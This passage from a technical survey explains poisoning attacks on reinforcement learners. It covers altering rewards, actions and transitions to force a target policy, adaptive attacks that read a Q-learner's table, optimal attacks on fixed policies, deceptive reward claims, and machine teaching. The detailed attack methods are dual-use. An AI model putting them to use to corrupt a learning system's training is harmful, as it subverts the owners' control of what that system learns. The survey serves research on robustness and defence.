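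An attacker may not be able to report such a reward. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues keep all false rewards between 0 and 1 in their black-box attack on linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known state and action features. This structure lets the attacker apply what it learns about one state-action pair to others. For the first $T_1$ episodes, the attacker feeds the learner rewards designed to make the target policy look best within a chosen set of states. As the learner comes to follow that policy, the attacker learns the policy's value from the true rewards. It then switches to fixed penalties on non-target actions, plus a limited correction to the target's rewards to compensate for the earlier interference.

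The main part of the cost grows as $\sqrt{T\,T_1}+T/\sqrt{T_1}$, because a first stage that is too short leaves the attacker poorly informed and one that is too long increases the cost. The best choice is about $T_1=\sqrt T$, which gives a cost of order $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 31,600 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for a cost of order $\sqrt T$. The guarantee applies to UCRL-type learners and holds only if the first stage succeeds in time and the penalties fit within the limits.

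### Changing the action on its way to the environment

Some attackers can't change the rewards or the environment's dynamics, but can change the agent's commands. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who alters a self-driving car's braking signal. The agent chooses an action, the attacker substitutes a different one, and the agent attributes the result to the action it chose. The number of changed actions measures the attacker's effort.

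An obvious method is to swap the best action with the target action. In the two-state MDP, the environment would execute "stay" whenever the agent chose "move", and "move" whenever it chose "stay". The agent would learn to choose "move", but the attacker would have to make the swap on nearly every step. The agent would also lose no reward, because it would still earn 1 per step.

An attacker can interfere less by replacing the agent's action only when it differs from the target action. The replacement is the action with the lowest Q-value under the target policy. This works only if every state has an action worse than the target action, so the target can't be the worst policy. If there are only two actions, the target action must be better than the other in every state, which means the target policy is already optimal. This attack therefore can't teach an agent in the two-state MDP always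 to move.

But suppose the MDP also had a "pause" action that kept the agent in place for a reward of −1. Whenever the agent chose "stay", the attacker could replace it with "pause", and the agent would learn that "stay" gives a reward of −1. The agent would observe the same thing if the attacker had instead cut the reward for "stay" from 1 to −1.

The expected number of changed actions is at most the agent's regret bound divided by $\Delta_{\min}$, the smallest gap over all states between the target action and the worst action. This calculation requires knowledge of the environment, but Liu and Lai's black-box attack, LCB-H, uses only the states, actions and rewards that pass between the agent and the environment.

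LCB-H has to estimate Q-values for a policy that the agent isn't yet following. So when the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker replaces it with the target action with probability $1-1/H$, and with a suspected worst action with probability $1/H$. The attacker gives extra weight to episodes in which it substituted the target action, to correct for how often that happens. The weights never exceed $e$, about 2.72, so a few unusual episodes can't dominate the estimates. The suspected worst action is the one whose Q-value has the smallest lower confidence bound, so the attacker keeps testing an action until it has enough data to rule it out.

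With probability $1-4p$, the number of changed actions is at most

$$\frac{H\big(\mathcal R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\log(1/p)\,\mathcal R(T)}\big)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{307\,|S||A|H^4\log(2|S||A|T/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

where $\mathcal R(T)$ bounds the agent's dynamic regret and $T$ is the total number of steps. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for each episode separately. Liu and Lai need this stricter measure because the attacker's guess about the worst action changes, so the environment the agent experiences changes too. Against UCB-H, a version of Q-learning with an exploration bonus, they prove that the cost grows only logarithmically.

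They also simulated LCB-H against three learners, including UCB-H, on a ring of ten states with five actions. Each run lasted a billion episodes of ten steps. The attack's cost grew logarithmically and nearly matched that of the same attack with full knowledge of the environment. The general theorem doesn't explain this result. Average rewards in the simulation lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so $\Delta_{\min}$ was at most 0.6, and the second term of the bound therefore exceeds 11 billion, more than the 10 billion steps in a run.

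An attacker who can change both actions and rewards needs no estimates. In Rangi and colleagues' attack, whenever the agent chooses a non-target action, the attacker sends the environment the target action instead and reports a reward of 0 to the agent. Every choice then has the same effect on the next state, but only the target action earns a reward. The total manipulation again grows as $\sqrt T$ for a learner whose regret grows at that rate. This attack assumes that every average reward is positive. In the two-state MDP, "move" has an average reward of 0, so the agent would see a tie there.

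*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends LCB-H to continuous actions, such as a steering angle. Because an agent can't be expected to match a continuous target exactly, the attacker accepts any action within a chosen distance of it. To find a bad action to substitute, the attacker repeatedly divides the range of actions into smaller regions and follows the region whose actions could plausibly be worst. The attacker again sees only states, actions and rewards. If the agent's dynamic regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the number of changed actions still does too.

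### Adjusting the attack while it runs

U2 separates exploring from attacking, and choosing when to switch is difficult. Li and colleagues let the attacker improve its poisoning continuously. It sits between the agent and the environment, sees each state, action, reward and next state, and may replace the reward and the next state before the agent records them. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, but must know which next states are possible after each action. With probability $\delta_{s,a}$, it replaces the true next state with a random one from that list, so the agent experiences

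$$\bar P_\delta(s'|s,a) = (1-\delta_{s,a})\,P(s'|s,a)+\frac{\delta_{s,a}}{|\mathcal S'_{s,a}|}$$

for each $s'$ in the list $\mathcal S'_{s,a}$. Every individual transition still looks possible. In the two-state MDP, each action has only one possible next state, so this replacement would do nothing and the attacker would have to change rewards.

The attacker looks for small values of $\delta$ and small reward changes that give the target action a Q-value at least $\varepsilon$ above the others. Li and colleagues treat the false reward as a quantity to estimate. After each observation, the attacker moves its false reward toward the value that would make its desired Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation. It then adjusts the Q-values and $\delta$ to bring the false rewards closer to the true ones while restoring the $\varepsilon$ margin. The attacker could instead penalize violations of the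 Bellman equation and reduce the penalty step by step, but each step would require two independent next states from the same state and action, and the environment supplies only one.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. Without interference, the agent would move right from the starting cell, but the target policy was to move down, through cells with a penalty of 5. After the attack, the agent valued moving down above its other actions by the required margin of 1. The attacker's Q-values settled at the same levels as the agent's. When the researchers penalized changes to transitions more heavily, the attacker changed transitions less and rewards more.

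The test was easier than a real attack because each round supplied one observation for every state and action, so the attacker never had to wait for the agent to explore. Li and colleagues do not prove that the method converges or that its total cost stays low. The method also raised the reward for moving down, the target action, so the attacker would have to keep raising the reward each time the agent took that action.

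## What does the attacker gain by watching the learner?

U2, the black-box attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, relies on learners that explore well. Zhang and colleagues study nearly the opposite case, in which the attacker reads the learner's entire Q-table and the learner explores badly.

The victim is an ε-greedy Q-learner. At each step, the attacker sees the state, the action, the next state, the true reward and the Q-table $Q_t$, and then adds a change $\delta_t$ of at most $\Delta$ in size to the reward. The attacker wants to minimize

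$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \mathbb{1}\big[Q_t \notin \mathcal{Q}^{\dagger}\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the attacker's rule for choosing $\delta_t$. The set $\mathcal{Q}^{\dagger}$ contains every Q-table that ranks a target action strictly first in each state where the attacker wants a particular action. The cost is therefore the number of steps on which the learner's policy is not yet the target. A wrong entry for a distant state counts even if the agent is nowhere near that state, whereas the average mismatch counts only the actions the agent takes.

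### Leading the agent to the states that matter

Zhang and colleagues' running example is a chain of five states with the goal at the right-hand end. The agent starts next to the goal and can go left or right. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal adds 1 and ends the episode. The best policy always goes right. The target policy does too, except in the leftmost state, where it goes left into the wall. The true Q-values there are about 0.39 for "right" and 0.25 for "left", so the gap the attacker has to close is small, but it is in the state the agent has the least reason to visit.

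The Fast Adaptive Attack corrects one Q-table entry at a time. Suppose the table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.9, and the agent first moves right into the goal. Its reward is 0.9 after the step penalty, which would raise the entry for "right" to 0.81. To make the agent prefer left, the attacker must bring that entry below the 0 for "left", say to −0.01, which means lowering the reward by $0.82/0.9$, or about 0.91. If the agent takes the wanted action instead, the attacker raises the reward until that action's entry is the highest. With two actions and no random exploration, one visit to a state is enough to set the agent's preference there.

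An attacker who used these corrections to teach the target policy directly would soon have the agent going right, and the agent would almost never reach the wall. The Fast Adaptive Attack first leads the agent there:

1. Rank the target states by how long the agent takes to reach them from the start, with the farthest first.
2. Correct the agent's entries so that it prefers the quickest route to the farthest target state, and fix the target action when it arrives.
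3. Repeat this for the next state on the list, but keep the target action in every state already finished.

In the chain, the attacker lures the agent left to the wall, teaches it to bump into the wall, and then teaches it the target action in the other states from left to right. The order matters because an agent that had already learned to go right in the state beside the wall could reach the wall only by a random move. Starting with the farthest state avoids this problem, because a farther state can't lie on the shortest route to a nearer one.

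### How many steps the attack needs

If $\Delta$ is large enough never to restrict the attacker, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$J \ \le\ m\,\Big(k\,|S|\,H+(|A|/\varepsilon)^{k}\, D_\varepsilon\Big), \qquad m=\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the largest number of visits, on average, that the attacker needs to teach the wanted action in a state, $k$ is the number of target states and $H$ is the longest possible episode. $D_\varepsilon$ is the average time an ε-greedy agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, if it takes the best route.

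The first term in the brackets covers the episodes in which the agent still meets states where it hasn't learned the attacker's current route. The second term covers the travel to the target states. A target action that the attacker has already fixed may point away from the next target state, and the agent then gets past only by picking the right action at random, with probability $\varepsilon/|A|$. Each state with a fixed target action can therefore multiply the travel time by $|A|/\varepsilon$, which is 20 with two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For four target states, the bound contains a factor of $20^4 = 160{,}000$.

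The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if $k$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $|S|$. For example, if $k = \log_2 |S|$, then $20^k$ is about $|S|^{4.3}$. With this $k$, the whole bound is polynomial in grid worlds, where $D_\varepsilon$ grows at most as $|S|^2$.

This guarantee does not cover the chain, because the chain's target policy names an action in every state before the goal, so $k$ grows with the length of the chain. The bound for five states is more than 355,000 times $D_\varepsilon$, but the attack took 30.4 steps on average in simulations. The proof holds for any order of the target states, so the bound has to account for blocked routes, which the farthest-first order avoids.

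For comparison, a non-adaptive attack took about 9,430 steps on the same chain. Both figures are averages over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps, but the limit on each change was 0.2 for the non-adaptive attack and 1 for the adaptive one. The difference in limits explains little of the gap, since larger limits helped the best non-adaptive attacks only slightly. They helped adaptive attacks a great deal. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no faster than non-adaptive ones, so reading the Q-table is of little use to an attacker who can make only small changes. (Below a certain size of change, no attack can succeed at all.)

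Zhang and colleagues then refined the Fast Adaptive Attack by using TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, to choose a correction to each reward change. The refined attack needed 13 steps. The original attack probably wastes time at the wall, where the agent keeps bumping until it makes a random move or the episode ends. Q-learning updates an entry only after the agent has moved, so an attacker can avoid this by letting the agent step left and, on that same step, reporting a reward low enough that the state it just left now favours "right". One trip to the wall could then make every state on the way favour "right".

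The same comparison on a 10×10 grid shows when refinement is worthwhile. The attacker wanted the agent to take particular actions in a string of cells, each leading to the next. For the first target policy, the string began at the cell farthest from the agent's starting cell. Once the agent had learned the target action there, the target actions led it through the other cells, so refinement added little. For the second, the farthest cell was in the middle of the string, and refinement cut the attack from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

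In the two-state MDP, the attacker gains almost nothing by watching. Suppose the table starts at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and a fixed attack lowers the reward for "stay" from 1 to −1. The first time the agent stays in a state, its entry for "stay" drops to −0.5 while its entry for "move" remains at 0. The table matches the target after the agent has stayed once in each state. An adaptive attacker also has to wait for the agent to visit both states, which are only one step apart.

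### Are non-adaptive attacks exponentially slow?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can succeed in polynomial time, whereas non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps. Their evidence for the claim about non-adaptive attacks is a theorem, a calculation for the chain and a set of experiments, which support it to different degrees.

The theorem concerns one non-adaptive attack, which shifts the Q-values and then derives the rewards from them, much as Ma and colleagues do. Its cost is at most of order $L^5$, where $L$ is the number of steps within which the agent tries every action in every state. For ε-greedy exploration, $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of states. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't show that the attack is ever that slow, and it doesn't cover other non-adaptive attacks.

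The calculation for the chain does show exponential growth. Suppose the agent already follows the target policy and takes a random action with probability 0.1, so that it goes left with probability $p = 0.05$. Let $V_k$ be the average number of steps to the leftmost state from a state $k$ places to the left of the start. Then

$$V_k = 1+(1-p)\,V_{k-1}+p\,V_{k+1}, \qquad V_0 = 1+(1-p)\,V_0+p\,V_1$$

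with $V = 0$ in the leftmost state. The second equation differs because an agent that goes right from the start enters the goal and begins again. Solving these equations for chains of different lengths gives:

| States in the chain, including the goal | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps from the start to the wall | 20 | 420 | 8,040 | 152,840 | about 7 trillion |

With five states, the agent needs three random moves to the left in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000. That roughly matches the 9,430 steps the non-adaptive attack took. But the calculation assumes the agent already goes right everywhere else. A new agent with an empty table hasn't learned to do that yet, and the attacker's choice of rewards affects how far it wanders before it does.

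Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with each change limited to 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while the cost of both adaptive attacks grew linearly. They searched for the non-adaptive attacks with TD3, which does not reliably find the best possible attack, since it failed to find a complete adaptive attack when it started from scratch.

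Fixed rewards can strongly affect how an agent explores. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts a result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learners whose tables start at zero. If the only reward is for reaching a goal, learning can take a time exponential in the number of states, because the agent wanders at random until it finds the goal. If every step instead carries a penalty, $O(|A||S|^2)$ steps are enough, because tried actions look worse than untried ones and the agent searches systematically. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) finds a similar contrast for ε-greedy agents, which take exponential time with a goal reward and polynomial time with a fixed shaped reward.

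A non-adaptive attacker could try to exploit this by adding potential-based rewards to a fixed attack. These rewards would leave the target policy optimal and make the agent explore as if it had started with high value estimates for every state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that adding potential-based rewards has the same effect on learning as starting the Q-table at different values. In a deterministic environment, an agent finds a goal in polynomial time if those values are too high, but may take exponential time if they are too low.

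That doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, because these results concern how soon an agent finds a goal or a good policy. Zhang and colleagues' attacker needs the correct ranking in every target state, including the wall, which the target policy leads away from. An optimistic agent might visit the wall early and stop visiting the left-hand side of the chain before its entries there are in the right order. So it remains unproved whether every non-adaptive attack on the chain takes exponentially many steps.

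The slowness also depends on the victim and the measure of success. A learner such as UCRL explores deliberately, and Rakhsha and colleagues' fixed attacks on such learners have polynomial bounds on the average mismatch. By that measure, the chain hardly needs an attack, because an unpoisoned agent that has learned to go right already takes the target action on about 95% of its steps. It starts next to the goal and seldom gets as far as the wall.

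### Attacking as a control problem

The Fast Adaptive Attack was designed by hand, and Zhang and colleagues also describe how an attacker could look for a better one. From the attacker's side, the victim and its environment together form a single system that responds to each reward change, so the attacker faces a sequential decision problem of its own. Its parts are:

- The state is $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, r_t, Q_t)$, so it includes everything the learner currently believes.
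- The action is a number $\delta_t$ between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$.
- The transition consists of the victim's Q-learning update, its next ε-greedy choice and the environment's response.
- The loss is 1 for every step on which the Q-table does not match the target.

These parts make up an MDP, but a loss that is always 0 or 1 gives a search algorithm little guidance, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with

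$$\rho(\xi_t) = \sum_{s\in S^{\dagger}}\big[w_t(s)-u_t(s)+\eta\big]_+$$

where $\xi_t$ is the attacker's state, $S^{\dagger}$ is the set of target states and $\eta$ is a small margin. In state $s$, $u_t(s)$ is the learner's highest Q-value for a target action and $w_t(s)$ is its highest Q-value for any other action. This loss shrinks gradually as the target actions catch up with the others.

When TD3 started from scratch on this problem, it never achieved all the target actions on chains of 6 and 12 states or on either grid task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its random exploration rarely led the victim to the more remote target states, so TD3 learned to fix only the states that the victim often visited. TD3 no longer had this difficulty when it started from the Fast Adaptive Attack. Each search ran for five million steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps) to find an attack that lasts a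 few dozen steps, so an attacker could do this only in a simulation of the victim and its environment.

However, the attacker may not need direct access to the Q-table. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies a player who repeatedly plays a game against Q-learning opponents. The player knows the opponents' learning rule, starting values and payoffs, and sees every action, so it can compute their Q-values exactly by running the same updates. Zhang and colleagues' attacker could do the same, since it sees every reward it passes on.

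### When the best attack can be computed efficiently

Standard planning methods solve an MDP in time polynomial in its number of states, but a Q-table holds real numbers, so the attacker's MDP has infinitely many. Arslantas and colleagues round the Q-values to a finite grid and prove that the error in the computed values is at most

$$\frac{d\,\sqrt{|B|}}{\tau\,(1-\gamma)^3}\,\max|u|$$

where $d$ is the largest rounding error, summed over the entries, and $|B|$ is the number of actions open to the opponents together. The number $\tau$ sets how randomly they choose, and $\max|u|$ is the largest payoff to the strategic player.

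Suppose one opponent has two actions, payoffs lie between −1 and 1, $\tau = 1$ and the discount factor is 0.9. The player's total value is then at most 10, and guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a grid of about 8 million points. That is manageable, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of entries, and even the five-state chain has eight entries outside the goal.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the optimal attack is easy to compute if the victim follows a fixed policy and doesn't learn. The attacker can alter the environment's state, the victim's observations, the action that reaches the environment and the reward. It has its own reward function $g(s,a,r)$. For example, to make the victim act like a target policy as often as possible, the attacker sets $g = 1$ when the action matches the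 target and $g = 0$ otherwise.

Each time step can be split into four moments, one for each possible alteration. The attacker only has to remember what has happened so far in the current step, so its own problem is an MDP. The state of this MDP is the true state at the first moment, and the observation, action and reward are added in turn at the next three. In the two-state MDP with two possible rewards, this gives at most $2+4+8+16 = 30$ states. The attacker can compute its best attack in polynomial time if there are finitely many possible rewards or if it leaves rewards alone. If it doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy, it can learn the best attack by ordinary reinforcement learning, from a polynomial amount of interaction. The result also extends to linear environments with linear victim policies.

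In a test on a 10×10 grid, the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. Without an attack, the victim earned a value of 3. The best attack on the victim's observations reduced its value to −100 by leading it into lava, and the best attack on its actions reduced it to −160. Moving the victim directly to other cells reduced its value only to 0, because the victim walked out of the lava at once.

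False rewards cannot teach a victim with a fixed policy of this kind, since its next action depends only on what it observes. For rewards to matter, the victim needs a memory. McMahan and colleagues extend their method to victims with a finite memory by adding its contents to the attacker's state. The time to compute the best attack then grows polynomially with the size of the victim's policy, written out as a list of action probabilities for every possible history. If a victim in the two-state MDP remembers its last ten states, actions and rewards, and there are two possible rewards, the list has $8^{10}$ entries, or about a billion. A Q-learner's table depends on everything since training began, so the result gives no efficient way to compute the best attack on it.

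A victim who wants the best guaranteed outcome must choose a policy knowing that the attacker will respond optimally. Even approximating that policy is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. Without observation attacks, a victim who sees the true state and plans over a fixed number of steps can find its best defence in polynomial time, provided there are finitely many rewards or the attacker can't change the rewards. On the grid, the defended victim walked between the two unsafe regions and still earned 3.

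Some agents fall between a fixed policy and a learner. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that learns new tasks from a record of its recent interactions. Its weights stay fixed, but false rewards in that record change what it does next. The adaptive attacker in the paper uses the agent's past interactions as well as its latest step. The researchers train this attacker instead of computing an optimal attack, and it tries to lower the agent's true reward without steering it toward a target policy.

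Finding the best strategy against a victim that keeps learning can be intractable. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, study a player whose opponent uses multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method that favours actions in proportion to how well they have done so far. They encode a version of the travelling salesman problem in the game to show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds $T$ can always come within $cT$ of the best possible total reward, for some constant $c > 0$. The player's average shortfall per round can therefore stay above a fixed amount however long the game lasts. Other researchers have found efficient methods for special cases, such as games with two actions per player and learners with a small memory.

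This result doesn't apply directly to reward poisoning, because the player can influence the learner only through its own moves in the game. An attacker who can rewrite rewards has more freedom. The Fast Adaptive Attack shows that a good attack on a Q-learner can be easy to compute even if the best one isn't. The smallest number of steps any teacher would need, called the teaching dimension, is a separate question.

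False information can also make planning easier for the attacker. *Inception* (McMahan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who misrepresents its own rewards to a victim who plans rationally. In one game, the victim chooses up or down and the attacker chooses left or right. The attacker earns 5 for up and left, the victim earns 1 for up and right or for down and left, and all other payoffs are zero. A victim who knows these payoffs expects left and plays down, so the attacker earns nothing. If the attacker convinces the victim that it prefers right, the victim plays up, and the attacker plays left and earns 5.

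Finding the best lie is hard in general, because the attacker has to predict how the victim will reason about every possible lie. The attacker can solve the problem in polynomial time if it considers only false rewards that make one of its own strategies look best whatever the victim does. A rational victim will then expect the attacker to use that strategy and choose the best response to it.

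## How quickly can a reinforcement learner be taught a policy?

Machine teaching is the inverse of machine learning. The teacher already knows a rule and looks for the smallest dataset from which a learner will infer it.

Suppose a learner has to find a threshold from whole numbers between 1 and 100, each labeled "yes" if it is at or above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If the threshold is 42, the teacher needs two examples, 41 with a "no" and 42 with a "yes", because no other threshold fits both. A learner that picks which numbers to ask about can halve the range each time, so it needs at most seven. A learner that gets numbers at random needs 150 on average, because it can't be sure until it has seen both 41 and 42.

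The teaching dimension of a class of rules is the number of examples a teacher needs for the hardest rule in it. In the notation of Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, it is

$$TD(C)=\max_{c\in C}\ \min\{|U| : c \text{ is the only rule in } C \text{ that fits every example in } U\}.$$

For thresholds it is 2.

A teacher of a sequential task can't just give the agent the two best examples, because the agent has to reach a state before it can learn anything there, and where it goes depends on its own choices and on chance. Each reward also shifts only the agent's estimate for the action it has just taken, without identifying the right action.

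### Four teachers of a Q-learner

In *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020) worked out how many samples this takes. Their learner is ε-greedy, where ε is now the probability that it takes an action other than the one it ranks highest. The teacher sees the Q-table, knows the update rule and can report any reward, however large. It can therefore move the action just taken to the top or bottom of the ranking in that state, or leave the table unchanged. Teaching ends once the target action ranks first in every state, even if the Q-values are wrong.

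The teaching dimension is then the average number of steps the best teacher needs in the worst case, over all target policies, starting tables and MDPs of a given size. It depends on what the teacher controls besides the rewards:

| The teacher also controls | Steps in the worst case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions and every state | $S$ | 20 |
| Every state | $S(A-1)$ | 80 |
| Which of the possible next states occurs | $O\big(SAH\,(\tfrac{1}{1-\varepsilon})^{D}\big)$ | up to about 8,950 |
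| Nothing | $O\big(SAH\,(\tfrac{1}{p_{\min}(1-\varepsilon)})^{D}\big)$ | up to about 9.2 million |

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the episode length, $D$ is the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach, and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. The example has 20 states, 5 actions, $H=20$, $D=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=0.5$.

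The most powerful teacher needs one step per state. In the two-state MDP, suppose the agent has already learned the true values, 10 for "stay" and 9 for "move", and has a learning rate of 0.5. The teacher makes it move from A and reports a reward of 2.2. The discounted value of the next state is 9, the same as the current value of "move", so that value rises by half the reward, to 10.1, and "move" now ranks above "stay". The teacher then does the same in B, after which the agent prefers "move" in both states.

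If the agent chooses its own actions, the teacher may have to demote the alternatives one at a time. Suppose there are five actions and the agent ranks the target action last. A greedy agent tries the other four in turn, and each time the teacher reports a reward low enough to move that action to the bottom of the ranking. An agent that explores might try the target action early, or might waste a visit on an action the teacher has already demoted. When the target action starts last, these two effects cancel exactly, and the average stays at four visits.

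The weakest teacher in the table is a reward poisoner with no limit on the size of its changes. It still needs only three steps in the two-state MDP, because actions are deterministic and a greedy agent only has to stay once in each state and move once from A to B.

### Why distance is expensive

Zhang and colleagues construct an MDP, which they call the peacock, to show that the exponential factor is unavoidable. A long neck of states leads to a fan of tail states. In each neck state, only one action can move the agent forward, and every other action sends it to a dead end, where it stays until the episode ends. The teacher wants to change the agent's choice in every tail state.

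Even an agent that already prefers the forward action everywhere gets through a neck of ten states only if it never explores on the way, which has a probability of $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Each visit to the tail therefore takes about 2.9 episodes on average. With 20 states, nine are in the tail and each needs four visits, so any teacher needs at least about 2,070 steps on average.

A teacher who can choose the next state can move the learner forward however unlikely that move is, as long as it is possible. If the teacher controls only rewards, the learner has to make each forward move by chance. When the forward action succeeds half the time, the chance of getting through the neck in one episode falls to $0.45^{10}$, or about 1 in 2,900.

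Their teaching method, NavTeach, comes close to these limits. It has three parts:

1. Draw a tree of the shortest routes from the starting state to every other state.
2. Order the states so that each one comes after all the states beyond it on the tree.
3. For each state in turn, teach the agent the route there and then the target action.

Later routes never pass through a state that has already been taught, and the teacher has to teach each branch of the tree only once. The Fast Adaptive Attack also teaches the farthest states first, but its bound doesn't depend on the order. On the five-state chain, where that bound was enormous, the bound for NavTeach is about ten maximum-length episodes.

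Random exploration makes an agent harder to teach. A greedy agent might never find a good policy by itself, but a teacher who can choose among the possible next states can teach it in on the order of $SAH$ steps. If the teacher controls only rewards, the exponential factor $(1/p_{\min})^D$ remains in the worst case, even for a greedy agent.

Zhang and colleagues compare their bounds with an efficient learner that has no teacher, which needs on the order of $H^3SA/\delta^2$ steps to come within $\delta$ of the best policy. If every state is reasonably easy to reach, a learner with a teacher needs on the order of $HSA$ steps, which is 400 times fewer for episodes of 20 steps, before counting the $1/\delta^2$ factor. The comparison is not exact, because the unaided learner can ignore states it almost never visits, while the teacher has to teach the right action in every state. That requirement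 is why teaching can take exponentially many steps when some states are hard to reach.

These bounds are for the worst case. Finding the fastest way to teach a particular agent in a particular environment is NP-hard when the teacher can choose only among possible next states, because the agent may have to visit every state by the shortest tour, as in the travelling salesman problem. The bounds also assume that rewards can be any size. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a single reward may not be enough to reorder the actions, and Zhang and colleagues leave that case open. They extend their results to Sarsa, which may need twice as many visits to a state, but not to methods that adjust a policy directly.

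### Teaching by demonstration

A teacher can also show the agent what to do. If it can demonstrate the right action in any state, an agent that copies it can learn any policy from $S$ examples without exploring. The difficulty is choosing what to show. In Walsh and Goschin's billiards example, a good player sets up easy shots, so a pupil who only watches good play rarely sees a hard shot.

Much of the research concerns learners that infer a reward function from the demonstrations, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The learner assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the type of terrain in a cell. If the teacher takes action $a$ in state $s$, then $a$ must be at least as good as any other action $b$, so the weights $w$ must satisfy

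$$w^{\top}(\mu_{s,a}-\mu_{s,b}) \ge 0,$$

where $\mu_{s,a}$ lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect, with discounting, if it takes $a$ and then follows the teacher's policy. Many reward functions will always fit. An agent that always stays in the two-state MDP could be earning 1 for staying and 0 for moving, or 5 and 4.

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, choose demonstrations one at a time, each time picking the one that leaves the smallest volume of possible reward weights. The most useful demonstrations start where the alternatives are almost equally good. To teach that two kinds of terrain have the same reward weight, their algorithm starts its only demonstration at a point where the routes over each are equally long. In their simulations, learners given demonstrations from random starting points needed 16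 times as many to do as well on two navigation tasks, and 8 times as many on two others.

They then asked 80 people to teach these tasks. Of the 40 who received no advice, 5 chose an optimal set of demonstrations, compared with 17 of the 40 who were told to look for starting points with several good alternatives. The advice reduced the learner's remaining uncertainty on every task, but with ten people per group on each task, the difference was statistically significant on only one of the four. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) adapts this kind of guidance to people who train robots.

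Volume turned out to be a poor measure of the learner's remaining uncertainty. If two actions are equally good and the teacher demonstrates both, the weights must lie on a flat surface, which has no volume, so the algorithm stops even though the surface may contain very different reward functions. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from the set of all weights for which the teacher's policy is optimal. A finite list of inequalities bounds this set, and the teacher looks for the fewest demonstrations that together supply all of them. This is an instance of set cover, a standard problem with fast approximate solutions.

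On random grids of 81 cells with eight features, the volume method stopped after 8.5 demonstrated actions on average, even with ten million sample points, and the learner then chose wrongly in 18.6% of states. With Brown and Niekum's method, which used 17.2 actions, the learner chose wrongly in only 0.7% of states. Their method took about a second, while the volume method took nearly three hours. The savings that Cakmak and Lopes measured are more reliable because they compared learners that performed about equally well, but their maps had only three features.

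A learner that knows it has a teacher can learn from less data. Walsh and Goschin imagine a teacher flipping a biased coin until the pupil can tell which side it favours. If the first flip is heads and the teacher flips again, the pupil can conclude that the coin favours tails, whatever comes up next, because otherwise the teacher would have stopped. Brown and Niekum built a similar inference into a learner that favours reward functions the demonstrations would have taught well. It learned to sort balls into bins from fewer demonstrations than a standard method needed.

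Walsh and Goschin's teacher conveys the rules of an environment instead of a policy. In a simulated taxi task, it showed the conditions under which each action works, partly by trying actions that fail. Teaching all the conditions took 63 steps, or 45 if the learner could reason about the teacher's choices.

### Rewards that are quick to learn from and easy to read

A teacher may want rewards that are easy for people to read as well as quick to learn from. Potential-based shaping with the true state values makes the best action obvious from the immediate reward, but it gives nearly every state its own reward value. In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) look for rewards that meet both goals, partly because a short list of rewards is easier to check for poisoning.

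They allow non-zero rewards only at the goal and in a limited number of other states, and maximize

$$I(R) = -\sum_{h}\sum_{s}\sum_{a}\max\big(0,\ \delta^{*}(s,a)-\delta_h(s,a)\big).$$

The gap $\delta^{*}(s,a)$ is how much worse a non-optimal action $a$ is than the best action in the original task. The gap $\delta_h(s,a)$ measures the same difference under the new rewards for an agent that looks only $h$ steps ahead. A score of 0 means that a short-sighted agent sees the full loss from every mistake. The two-state MDP already scores 0, since staying beats moving by 1 immediately and by 1 over the whole future. Any policy that is optimal under the new rewards must also be optimal under the old ones.

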